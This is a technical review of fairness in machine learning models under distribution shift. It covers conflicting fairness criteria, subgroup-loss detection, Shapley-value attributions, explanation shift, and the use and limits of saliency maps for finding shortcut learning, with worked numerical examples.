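Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups, and 20% of each group is ill. Out of 1,000 people in either group, the model flags 160 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are healthy. The selection rate is 24%, and 67% of the flags are correct. Then prevalence in one group falls to 5%. Out of 1,000 people in that group, the model now flags 40 of the 50 who are ill and 95 of the 950 who are healthy, so the selection rate is 13.5% and only 30% of the flags are correct. The error rates are still equal across the groups, but the model no longer satisfies demographic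 parity, and a flagged person is much less likely to be ill in the group with lower prevalence.

Asiaee and Aryan show that demographic parity can hold after such changes only in two special cases. Either the model is useless, flagging ill and healthy people equally often, or the prevalence changes happen to offset each other exactly. In the example, where the model works equally well for both groups, prevalence would have to change by the same number of percentage points in each group for the changes to offset.

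### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

The example also shows why fairness criteria conflict even without distribution shift. Suppose the two groups, as they are after the change, live in one town, where 20% of the first group and 5% of the second are ill. The model has the same error rates in both groups, but its precision is 67% in the first and 30% in the second.

As the earlier calculation showed, a flag multiplies the odds of being ill by TPR / FPR. If two groups have the same error rates, a flag multiplies the odds by the same factor in both. Precision can then be equal only if the groups are equally likely to be ill, or if the model is an extreme case, such as one with no false positives. Chouldechova published a version of this result in 2017, and Kleinberg and colleagues separately published one the same year that uses calibrated scores instead of precision.

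A developer could restore equal precision with a stricter cut-off for the group with less disease. For instance, if the new cut-off flagged 38% of its ill members and 1% of its healthy ones, 67% of the flags would be right. But the model would then miss 62% of ill people in that group and 20% in the other. A doctor deciding whether to treat a flagged person needs to know the precision, while an ill patient has more to lose from a missed diagnosis, and we can't calculate whose concern should come first.

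### When the assumption fails

The guarantee for equalized odds depends on the assumption that prevalence changes while everything else within each group stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan tested their results partly on real datasets, but they resampled the data to fit this assumption. Their experiments therefore confirm the theory but don't show how often real shifts take this form.

The medical examples suggest that many do not. Statistical tests by Schrouff and colleagues indicated that the Colombian photographs differed from the American ones even among people of the same age and sex with the same condition. In the chest X-ray example, women's false positive rate rose by 3.9 points, which a change in prevalence alone could not cause at a fixed cut-off. (Yang and colleagues seem to have chosen cut-offs separately for each dataset, so a different cut-off may account for some of the rise.)

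A model that is fair in one clinic can be unfair in another even when the disease and the equipment are the same. If one clinic sees patients soon after their symptoms begin and another sees them months later, the first will have milder cases. The model will miss more of these because they are harder to distinguish from healthy patients. If women at the first clinic come earlier than men, the extra missed cases will be mainly women.

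### Finding the subgroups that lose most

Comparing men with women, or young with old, can miss a loss concentrated in a group nobody thought to check. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for such groups. It extends the kind of analysis that Cai and colleagues applied to average losses.

The user first chooses the smallest subgroup worth considering, such as 5% of patients, and the smallest loss that matters. For a subgroup G, let R_old(x) and R_new(x) again be the model's average loss in the old and new settings for people with characteristics x. The change in loss then splits in two:

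change for G = (E_new[R_old | G] − E_old[R_old | G]) + E_new[R_new − R_old | G]

The part in brackets is the loss from covariate shift, and the last part is the loss from concept shift. SHIFT tests whether either part exceeds the chosen limit in any sufficiently large subgroup. A search through many subgroups will nearly always find one that did badly by chance, so SHIFT finds a suspicious subgroup in one portion of the data and tests it on another.

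If the test finds a large loss, a second stage looks for the variables responsible. It checks whether a change in only a few of them, such as age and sex, would be enough to produce the loss, and flags those variables when the data cannot rule this out. A flag is therefore a lead to investigate, especially in a small dataset, where many explanations may remain possible.

In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected a harmful covariate shift 94% of the time and a harmful concept shift 56% of the time, compared with 46% and 26% for the better of two rival tests. SHIFT still missed nearly half of the concept shifts, so a hospital can't treat a negative result as proof that no subgroup has suffered.

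Singh and colleagues also tried SHIFT on a model trained on Nebraska census data to predict who had public health insurance. The model's accuracy fell by 13.7% on average in Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, in which concept shift reduced accuracy by 19.4%, and it identified demographic variables as a possible explanation.

The researchers then compared three repairs. Retraining the model for everyone on all the variables raised its overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.730, as did retraining it for everyone on only the employment-related variables chosen by a rival method. Both made the model worse for some people. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic variables SHIFT had identified, gave an AUC of 0.748. For the people harmed by retraining on all the variables, AUC was 0.418 after that retraining, which is worse than guessing, and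 0.664 after the targeted update. The confidence intervals for the three repairs overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is plausible but uncertain.

The second case was a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge. It was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up about 42% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT flagged one variable, the number of emergency visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this, the test no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift.

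Someone looking only at the accuracy figures might have blamed the model or the new hospital's patients. Retraining could even have hidden the error by making the model compensate for a badly recorded number.

### Can training keep a model fair across sites?

A developer often has to choose a model before seeing any data from the places that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing, using 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Models that encoded the least information about the patient's group had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes such information, did best. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, greatly overstate the certainty. A rank test on 42 combinations cannot give a value that small, so the researchers must have calculated them from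 resampled data.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) helps explain why removing group information can help at a new hospital even when it doesn't improve accuracy at the old one. A well-trained model uses signs of a patient's sex only if they help predict the labels in its training data. If the test data come from the same distribution, those signs are just as useful there, and removing them discards that information. If the signs were never useful, the model would not have encoded them, and removal changes nothing. So removal can improve predictions only if the link between sex and the labels is different in the new setting. Their proof assumes unlimited data, but it fits with earlier studies that found no consistent benefit when training and test data matched.

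Training data can differ from the data a model is later tested on because of a labelling fault that affects only one group. Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as "healthy" in several sets of medical images, then trained models on these labels and tested them on correct ones. When the groups were hard to tell apart in the images, the models learned mostly from the other group's correct labels, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more when the images clearly revealed the group, as chest X-rays reveal sex, because the models could then learn the faulty pattern for that group alone.

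But group information is sometimes medically relevant. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a model that ignored sex would leave out a real cause of the disease. Jones and Glocker argue that every method for reducing bias relies on assumptions about what caused the differences in the data and which of those causes are unfair. Two hospitals could have identical datasets produced by different causes and need opposite corrections.

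Other methods give firm guarantees by assuming that only certain things change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) considers changes in group size. If a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall approval rate can be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on the mix. If it approves the same share of both, the mix doesn't affect the overall rate. The paper's training method builds on this and doesn't require the developer to know the new mix in advance. But the guarantee for approval rates assumes that people within each group stay the same, which was not true of the older patients in Colombia.

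Asiaee and Aryan propose restoring demographic parity after prevalence has changed by estimating each group's new prevalence from unlabelled data and then setting a separate cut-off for each group. On census data with a moderate artificial shift, this reduced the gap in selection rates from 18.9 to 1.3 points, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. In a separate simulation, the same kind of correction raised the gap in error rates from about 3 points to 15, as the conflict between the criteria would suggest. The method also requires data on each person's group, and separate cut-offs could raise the legal problem of disparate treatment.

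Adding training data from a second site may not make a model fairer at a third. Schrouff and colleagues retrained their skin model on the US cases together with those from Australia and New Zealand, which roughly doubled the training data. The age gap in Colombia was still 11.4 points. That figure appears to be based only on the model's first choice, and by this measure the gap was 11.5 points before the retraining.

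Retraining a model for a new setting does not always remove disparities between groups. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* examined a model that predicts prolonged opioid use, using patients of the US Veterans Health Administration as the external test group. Retraining improved the model's overall AUC, but disparities remained for Hispanic patients, people who had taken opioids before and people with several serious illnesses.

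A correction that works on one kind of image may also do less on another. *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested a new training method on two datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, it cut the gap in true positive rates between the sexes from 12.0 points to 0.7. On eye scans, it cut the same gap only from 7.2 points to 5.6, and the gap in false positive rates grew from 2.2 to 4.8. These were different models for different tasks, so the results do not measure what happens when one model is used in a new setting, but they show that a developer has to test the correction again for each new use.

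Few developers of medical models seem to do this testing. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that identify standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested their model at an outside centre, where accuracy typically fell by about 6 points. Eleven compared results across groups of mothers, and five found significant gaps of more than 5 points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. None of the 78 tested a correction for such gaps on new patients in a study planned in advance.

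## How can explanations of a model's outputs reveal bias or shift?

Disaggregated evaluation can show that a model makes more mistakes on one group, but not which input causes them. A lender that rejects too many good applicants from one group needs to know whether the cause is income, postcode or something else, because each would need a different fix. Feature attribution can suggest the cause. It can also give a sign of distribution shift before anyone knows whether the new outputs are correct.

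A single explanation is seldom enough for either purpose. The more useful methods compute attributions for many cases and look for patterns in them.

### Dividing up the credit

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among members who had contributed unequally. Feature attribution often uses the same calculation, with the model's inputs as the team members and the difference between its output for one case and its average output as the winnings.

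Suppose a clerk learns an applicant's details one at a time. Before learning any, the clerk's best guess of the applicant's score is the average score. Each detail then raises or lowers the expected score, by an amount that can depend on what the clerk already knew. If the details are a model's inputs, an input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over every possible order of learning them.

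Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to applicants who have both a high income and high savings, and 0 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have a high income and half have high savings, independently of each other, so the average score is 0.25. For an applicant who has both, learning the income first raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5, and learning the savings then raises it to 1. In the other order, savings add 0.25 and income adds 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of 0.375, and the two values add up to 0.75, the difference between this applicant's score and the average.

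For input j of a case x, where the model f has p inputs in all, the formula is:

S_j = Σ_T [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ val(T ∪ {j}) − val(T) ]

val(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T] − E[f(X)]

T is a set of inputs the clerk already knows, and the sum covers every such set that leaves out j. The term val(T) is the expected output given those inputs, minus the average output. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before j. With 20 inputs, the sum for each input covers more than half a million sets, so software usually approximates it.

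For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula reduces to the input's weight times its distance from the average:

S_j = β_j × (x_j − E[X_j])

A lender might compute a score as 2 × income + 3 × postcode index, with both inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. One applicant has an average income of 0.5 and a postcode index of 0.2, compared with an average index of 0.6. Relative to the average applicant, income contributes 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 and postcode contributes 3 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −1.2. The applicant scores 1.6 and the average score is 2.8, so postcode explains the entire shortfall. Income contributes zero only because this applicant's income is average. The model still uses income, and a richer applicant with the same postcode index would get a higher score.

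### From one low score to a proxy

The −1.2 explains one applicant's score, but it is not evidence of bias, because people in every group may live in that postcode. To find a proxy, an auditor has to compare contributions across groups.

Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two groups of equal size with the same average income, and group membership is not an input to the model. The postcode index averages 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Postcode then contributes 3 × (0.8 − 0.6) = +0.6 to the average score in group A and −0.6 in group B, while income contributes nothing to either average. Group B's average score is 1.2 points lower, and all of that difference comes from postcode.

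When a model receives race or sex as an input, an auditor has to examine the contributions of all the inputs, because outputs can differ between groups even if the contribution of race or sex is zero. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs. The first takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The second is the group, which is the square of the first and so is either 1 or 4. The model's output depends only on the first input, so the group's contribution is zero for everyone, yet the outputs are −1 or 1 in one group and −2 or 2 in the other.

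### A test for unequal treatment

Mougan and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. They define equal treatment as the requirement that the contributions have the same distribution in every group:

P(S(f,X) | A=a) = P(S(f,X) | A=b)

Here S(f,X) lists how much each input contributed to the model's output for a person. To test the requirement, an auditor computes these lists for a sample of people, trains a second classifier to guess each person's group from the list alone, and measures the classifier's AUC on people who were not in its training data. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, the model uses the inputs differently for the different groups, and the second classifier's weights indicate which inputs are responsible.

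The test requires knowing each person's group but not the correct answers, so a lender can run it straight away instead of waiting years to find out who repaid.

The criterion is stricter than demographic parity. Because a person's contributions add up to the difference between their output and the average output, groups with identical distributions of contributions must also have identical distributions of outputs. The reverse doesn't hold, because contributions can cancel out, as Ferrara warned. Suppose a hiring score adds a test result to an interview rating. One group averages two points above the mean on the test and two below it in the interview, and the other group has the opposite pattern. Their total scores can have exactly the same distribution, so a comparison of hiring rates would show no difference even though the contributions are very different.

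Mougan and colleagues checked the test on artificial data that included an input correlated with the group. When that input was relevant to the answer, the AUC rose as the correlation became stronger. When it was irrelevant, the AUC stayed at about 0.5. A classifier that guessed the group from the raw inputs raised a false alarm in the second case, because it detected a difference in the data that didn't affect the model.

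They then applied the test to a model that predicted income from US census data, comparing pairs of racial groups. The second classifier could tell the groups apart better from the contributions than from the predictions. Education was a strong source of the difference, and hours worked per week mattered less.

The name "equal treatment" is somewhat misleading. A model that gives everyone the same credit for each year of education will fail the test if one group has had less education, even though many people would say the model treats everyone equally. A failed test is better understood as identifying inputs whose use needs to be justified.

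### Has the model's behaviour changed?

The same method can compare old data with new data. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, use it to monitor a model after its release. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the contributions for a set of old cases that the model did not train on.
2. Compute them for the new cases.
3. Label each list of contributions "old" or "new", and train a second classifier on some of them to tell which is which.
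4. Measure this classifier's AUC on the rest.

An AUC near 0.5 means the model is using its inputs much as it did before. A higher AUC means its use of them has changed, even though nobody has altered the model.

Comparing how much each input contributes to the model's outputs can catch changes that comparing the raw inputs would miss. Suppose a lender's model counts a large loan heavily against people with low incomes but hardly at all against people with high incomes. In the old data, loan size was unrelated to income. Now the poorest applicants ask for the largest loans. The distributions of income and loan size are each the same as before, so checking the inputs separately reveals no change. But the contributions change, because many more applicants have the combination that the model penalises.

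Mougan and colleagues simulated a change of this kind with 50,000 old and 50,000 new cases. The correlation between two inputs rose from 0 to 0.2, while each input's distribution stayed the same. Standard tests on the two inputs gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, which are not evidence of a change. The same tests on the contributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

Comparing raw inputs can also cause false alarms. If a hospital changes the format of a field that the model ignores, the inputs look different but the model's outputs are unaffected. The ignored field has a Shapley value of zero before and after the change, so the second classifier has nothing to detect.

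The method's advantage over simpler ones is smaller than these examples suggest. In one experiment, the researchers gradually strengthened the correlation between two inputs and measured how closely each monitoring method followed the change. Explanation shift had a correlation of 0.99 with the true change, but simply comparing the model's predictions reached 0.97, while checking the raw inputs one at a time reached 0.01. In another experiment, they gradually added people from a racial group absent from the training data. Checking the raw inputs then worked as well as explanation shift, with 0.99 against 0.98.

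The simpler methods don't show which inputs are involved. The researchers trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran it on 2018 data from California and several other places. The inputs' contributions to the predictions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where the main difference was in how the model used place of birth. A developer who saw this would know to check how the model handles people born outside the mainland United States.

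Like other checks that don't use new correct answers, explanation shift can't detect concept shift on its own. The AUC doesn't measure lost accuracy, since a model can use its inputs in new proportions and still be right. Mougan and colleagues tested the method only on tables of data, so it may not work as well for images or text.

In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labelled Truth Data*, Mougan Navarro (2025) applies both tests after a model has produced outputs for new cases but before anyone has acted on them. The correct answers are not yet known at that stage, so error rates cannot be calculated. A warning from either test is a good reason to collect correct answers for some of the new cases.

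### What a saliency map shows

A single pixel seldom means anything alone, so Shapley values for individual pixels would be hard to interpret. Researchers instead show attributions for an image as a heatmap, called a saliency map, whose brightest areas influenced the output most.

One way to make such a map is layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards from the network's output, layer by layer, dividing each artificial neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it until it reaches the pixels. The pixels' shares add up to the output, much as Shapley values add up to the difference between the output and the average output.

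A single map is weak evidence about a model. It shows which pixels influenced the output but not what about them mattered, so a bright patch on a face could reflect hair, skin or a beard. Maps are also noisy, and they can change when developers retrain the same model from a different random starting point. Models can also use cues that people can't see. For example, a model can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't, so they would not recognise the relevant area if a map highlighted it.

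A shortcut may also appear in only some of the images. If it appears in one in five, someone who looks at five random maps has a 33% chance of not seeing it.

### Finding "Clever Hans" behaviour

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people around him. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports similar behaviour in an older type of image classifier. The classifier recognised horses very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, but its saliency maps for some horse pictures were brightest in the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

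The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's output for "horse" became much weaker, while the output of a neural network trained for the same task hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

People can't inspect thousands of maps by hand, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a map for every image in a category and groups similar maps together, so a person only has to examine a few examples from each group. For horses, SpRAy found four groups. One was based on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

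SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed the better of the two models. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the edges of any that weren't square. Pictures of aeroplanes usually had plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the resulting padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the maps by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

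Clustering does not always work this well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained a shortcut. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut.

### Shortcuts that move around

The source tag ended up in two groups because SpRAy compares the positions of bright areas. A watermark that could be in any corner might be split among four groups, each too small to attract attention.

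Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid this by naming the parts of each picture. A separate model outlines parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". The method averages the saliency within each part, then averages the results for parts with the same name across all the pictures. The output is a segment attribution table, which ranks the parts by influence.

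They tested this by planting a shortcut, a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures in a set of horses and zebras. They then trained several models, each with a different share of watermarked zebras, and tested each model on pictures with and without watermarks.

The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the zebra pictures in the training data had one. The influence was much slower to show in the model's accuracy. When 25% of the training zebra pictures had a watermark, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between watermarked and clean test pictures. When all of them had one, the difference was 50 points, because the model called every watermarked test picture a zebra and every clean one a horse.

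Hinns and Martens included "watermark" in the list of parts to outline, and they computed the tables from test pictures that all had a watermark. So the experiment shows that the method can confirm a suspected shortcut before accuracy reveals it, but it is weaker evidence that the method would find a shortcut nobody suspected.

They also used a public set of photographs in which each action has a typical background, such as climbing on a rock wall or diving underwater. They compared a model trained on these photographs with one also trained on photographs of the actions in other places. For all three actions shown, the person had more influence in the second model, and backgrounds such as rock and water generally had less. But the person was the most influential part in only one of the six tables, so even the better model depended heavily on the background.

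### Comparing three models

Demographic shortcuts are harder to name than a watermark. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR that can locate them even when people can't see the cue. To check whether a model uses signs of a person's sex, it compares three models:

- the model under test
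- a baseline trained for the same task on data balanced by sex
- a model trained to predict sex.

OSCAR makes a saliency map of every test image for each model. It divides the images into regions, ranks the regions within each image by importance, and takes each region's median rank over the whole dataset. If the tested model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex model's ranking in ways that the baseline can't explain. OSCAR measures this with a partial correlation, which removes from both rankings whatever the baseline's ranking predicts and then correlates what is left.

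The researchers planted strong links between sex and the answer each model had to learn. One model learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs of faces, of which all but 50 showed either blond women or men with other hair colours. The researchers also linked sex to fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and to Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The partial correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97 for faces, between 0.76 and 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

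To check that OSCAR does not report a shortcut in every model, the researchers trained further models on data with more exceptions, such as blond men. As the share of exceptions rose to 40%, the partial correlation fell to around zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. On the faces, the most important regions also moved from the lower part of the face towards the hair, which a model that detects hair colour should rely on. The X-ray shortcut was spread over much of the image, possibly because breast tissue casts a wide shadow.

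OSCAR also helps determine whether a model that encodes a patient's sex uses it, a question the chest X-ray study by Yang and colleagues left open. In one of Achara and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier could recover sex from the internal features of the biased face model with an AUC of 0.982, and from those of the balanced model with an AUC of 0.972. Although the two models encoded sex almost equally well, the biased one had much lower accuracy on its worst group and a much higher partial correlation.

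As a further check, the researchers used the maps to correct the biased models. Without retraining, they gave less weight inside the network to the shortcut regions and more to the regions relevant to the task. In one face model, accuracy for the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. With the same map shuffled at random, it averaged 21.1%, so the location of the regions mattered. The correction did little for X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% in another.

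The main practical difficulty is that the baseline must be trained on balanced data. A developer who has enough of this data can also measure the tested model's accuracy for each group directly, which is a simpler way to detect a problem. OSCAR adds to this by showing where in the image the problem comes from.

### Shortcuts in only some of the images

OSCAR produces one map for a whole dataset, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only a few images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) apply the three-model comparison to each image separately. They then sort the images into groups, usually eight, by where the signs of the shortcut and of the real task appear.

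They tested this on faces, chest X-rays, birds, tissue slides and skin lesions, again after planting strong correlations in the training data. Most of the waterbirds, for instance, were pasted onto pictures of water, and most of the landbirds onto pictures of forest. Of the ten images most typical of one group of faces, 90% showed men and 80% showed blond people, and the model was wrong about 90% of them. An auditor would quickly see from these images that the model had trouble with blond men.

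The groups can also direct an auditor to images that the model is likely to get wrong. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test images, then used those rates to rank the other half by risk. For every dataset and both types of network, the riskiest fifth of the ranked images contained substantially more than the fifth of the errors expected by chance. This method requires correct answers for the first half of the images, but not for the half being ranked.

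When the researchers covered the image regions marked as relevant to the task, accuracy usually fell a lot, by as much as 26.5 points for birds. Covering the shortcut regions had much weaker effects. Accuracy often stayed about the same, but the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed in some cases and widened in others. A covered patch is unfamiliar to the model, so this kind of test creates a small distribution shift of its own.

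Corrections inside the network worked better. The researchers reduced the weight of shortcut regions and increased the weight of task regions, then recomputed the maps and reduced the weight of the shortcut regions again, for a total of five rounds. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst groups in a vision transformer, one type of network.

| Images | Gap before | Gap after one round | Gap after five rounds |
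|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 23.7 | 19.7 | 13.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 36.9 | 24.1 | 16.6 |
| Birds | 41.6 | 31.9 | 23.9 |
| Tissue slides | 31.6 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Skin lesions | 38.2 | 30.8 | 31.7 |

Overall accuracy hardly fell in any of these cases, and for birds it rose by 4.5 points, so the maps must contain information about what the model was using. But large gaps remained, particularly for tissue slides and skin lesions, where the shortcut was the source of the image. Differences in staining, colour or resolution affect the whole image, so there may be no single region to suppress.

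Achara and colleagues caution that their maps do not prove what caused an output. A region can score highly when the tested model and the sex model both give it a lot of importance, but also when both give it unusually little. Someone must also name the attribute to check, such as sex or hospital, before the method can look for a related shortcut.

### From a gap to its cause

Suppose a hospital finds that its X-ray model misses more collapsed lungs in women than in men. The training data may have included too few women with the condition, or the model may have learned a shortcut related to sex.

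If pooled saliency maps show that the model relies on the area around the breasts more than a balanced model does, a shortcut is the more likely cause. The hospital can test this by altering that area in the images and checking whether the outputs change. If the outputs change, the hospital can try a correction and measure the error rates for women and men again on new patients. The explanation saves time by indicating where to look, but the hospital still needs the error rates to establish whether the correction worked.

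There is some evidence that explanations lead to better repairs. Delzer and Bender compared several ways of correcting image models that had learned a shortcut, using small datasets in which very few images lacked the shortcut. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, including GroupDRO. The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters images slightly so that the model's answer changes, then adds the altered copies to the training data. But most of the methods required someone to label which images contained the shortcut. The data held back for choosing settings also had so few images without the shortcut that Delzer and Bender could not reliably tell which version of a repair was best.

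## When do these explanations miss a bias or point to the wrong cause?

An explanation can show no sign of bias when a model is biased, and it can highlight a feature the model doesn't rely on. Researchers have measured both errors by planting shortcuts in training data, so that they know what the explanation should show.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the images. To test whether explanations could reveal such a shortcut, they planted three in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each shortcut appeared with only one answer. They counted a model as relying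 on a shortcut if adding it to other images switched the answer to the linked one more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then compared saliency maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and 0.5 to 0.7 means they are moderately similar.

| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
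|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they often looked similar when the model ignored it. Some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps. Even so, an auditor who saw the tag highlighted in one of the dog maps could hardly tell whether the model relied on it.

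The engineer may also have no tagged images to look at, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. On images without the tag, three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar between normal and defective models (0.32 to 0.42). The maps did differ, then, but an engineer with one model has nothing to compare its maps with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reveal an unknown shortcut, though the similarity scores alone don't establish that.

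They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. When the model was defective and nobody had mentioned shortcuts, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the model. Among people told about possible shortcuts, the median was 2 only for those using TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user names.

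Later work is more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a direct reply, argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested a method that looks for sounds that recur in a model's explanations. The method clearly described three of the four planted shortcuts the models had learned, but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms. However, four cases are very few, and a distinct sound is probably as easy to notice as a text tag.

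### Features that stand out

Maps may highlight a tag that the model ignores simply because the tag is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the collection:

- a shortcut version, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- a balanced version, with the watermark on half of each
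- a version with no watermarks.

The networks trained on the shortcut version learned the shortcut, and their AUC fell from 0.92 on pictures like those they were trained on to 0.79 on the balanced ones. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both.

All five attribution methods tested gave the watermark hardly more importance in networks that had learned it as a shortcut than in networks for which it had been useless in training, so they were poor evidence of what a network had learned. Whatever the training, the watermarked area received about twice the importance of an average area, and the same area without a watermark received about average importance. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while its role in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar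 maps.

The researchers also reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. Networks trained this way were about as accurate, but two of the methods now gave the area less importance when it had a watermark than when it didn't.

Some of the highlighting was justified. Networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on balanced pictures than on clean ones (0.87 against 0.90), so watermarks must have affected some of their outputs. The study also tested only one type of network and did not distinguish regions that counted for an answer from those that counted against it. But the balanced networks did almost as well when watermarks appeared, and their maps still highlighted the watermarks.

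This casts some doubt on how researchers found the horse classifier's source tag, since Clark and colleagues used the same attribution method with the same settings. The map may have highlighted the tag only because it stood out. The shortcut was still real, because editing the tag changed the classifier's outputs.

### Signals spread across the whole image

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, then darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures relied heavily on lightness, with an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when lightness was unrelated to the answer. Yet in four of the five explanation methods, the importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

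Saliency maps also have trouble with signals of this kind because there is no region to highlight. Suppose a chest X-ray has 50,000 pixels. A faint sign of the patient's race, spread evenly over all of them, accounts for 60% of the output, and a patch of disease covering 500 pixels accounts for the other 40%. Each pixel in the patch then gets about 67 times as much credit for the disease as any pixel gets for race. The map will show a bright patch on a dark background, which is what a doctor would hope to see, even though race contributed more to the output.

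Adebayo and colleagues found something similar with the blurred background. TCAV and all the attribution methods did poorly at showing that a model relied on it, even though the researchers knew it was there.

### Correlated inputs

In tables of data, the main difficulty is correlation. In the earlier city, where 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, a lender's model could output 1 (approve) for everyone in the north and 0 (reject) for everyone in the south. The model receives each applicant's group as an input but ignores it. The two groups are equal in size, so the average output is 0.5, while an applicant from group B who lives in the south gets 0.

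The Shapley formula given earlier is the conditional version, which averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's known details. Learning that the applicant belongs to group B lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0.2, and learning the postcode then lowers it to 0. If the postcode is learned first, it lowers the output by 0.5, and learning the group then changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of −0.15 for group and −0.35 for postcode.

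The interventional version fills in the unknown details from the whole population, regardless of what is already known. Learning the group then changes nothing, so group gets 0 and postcode gets −0.5.

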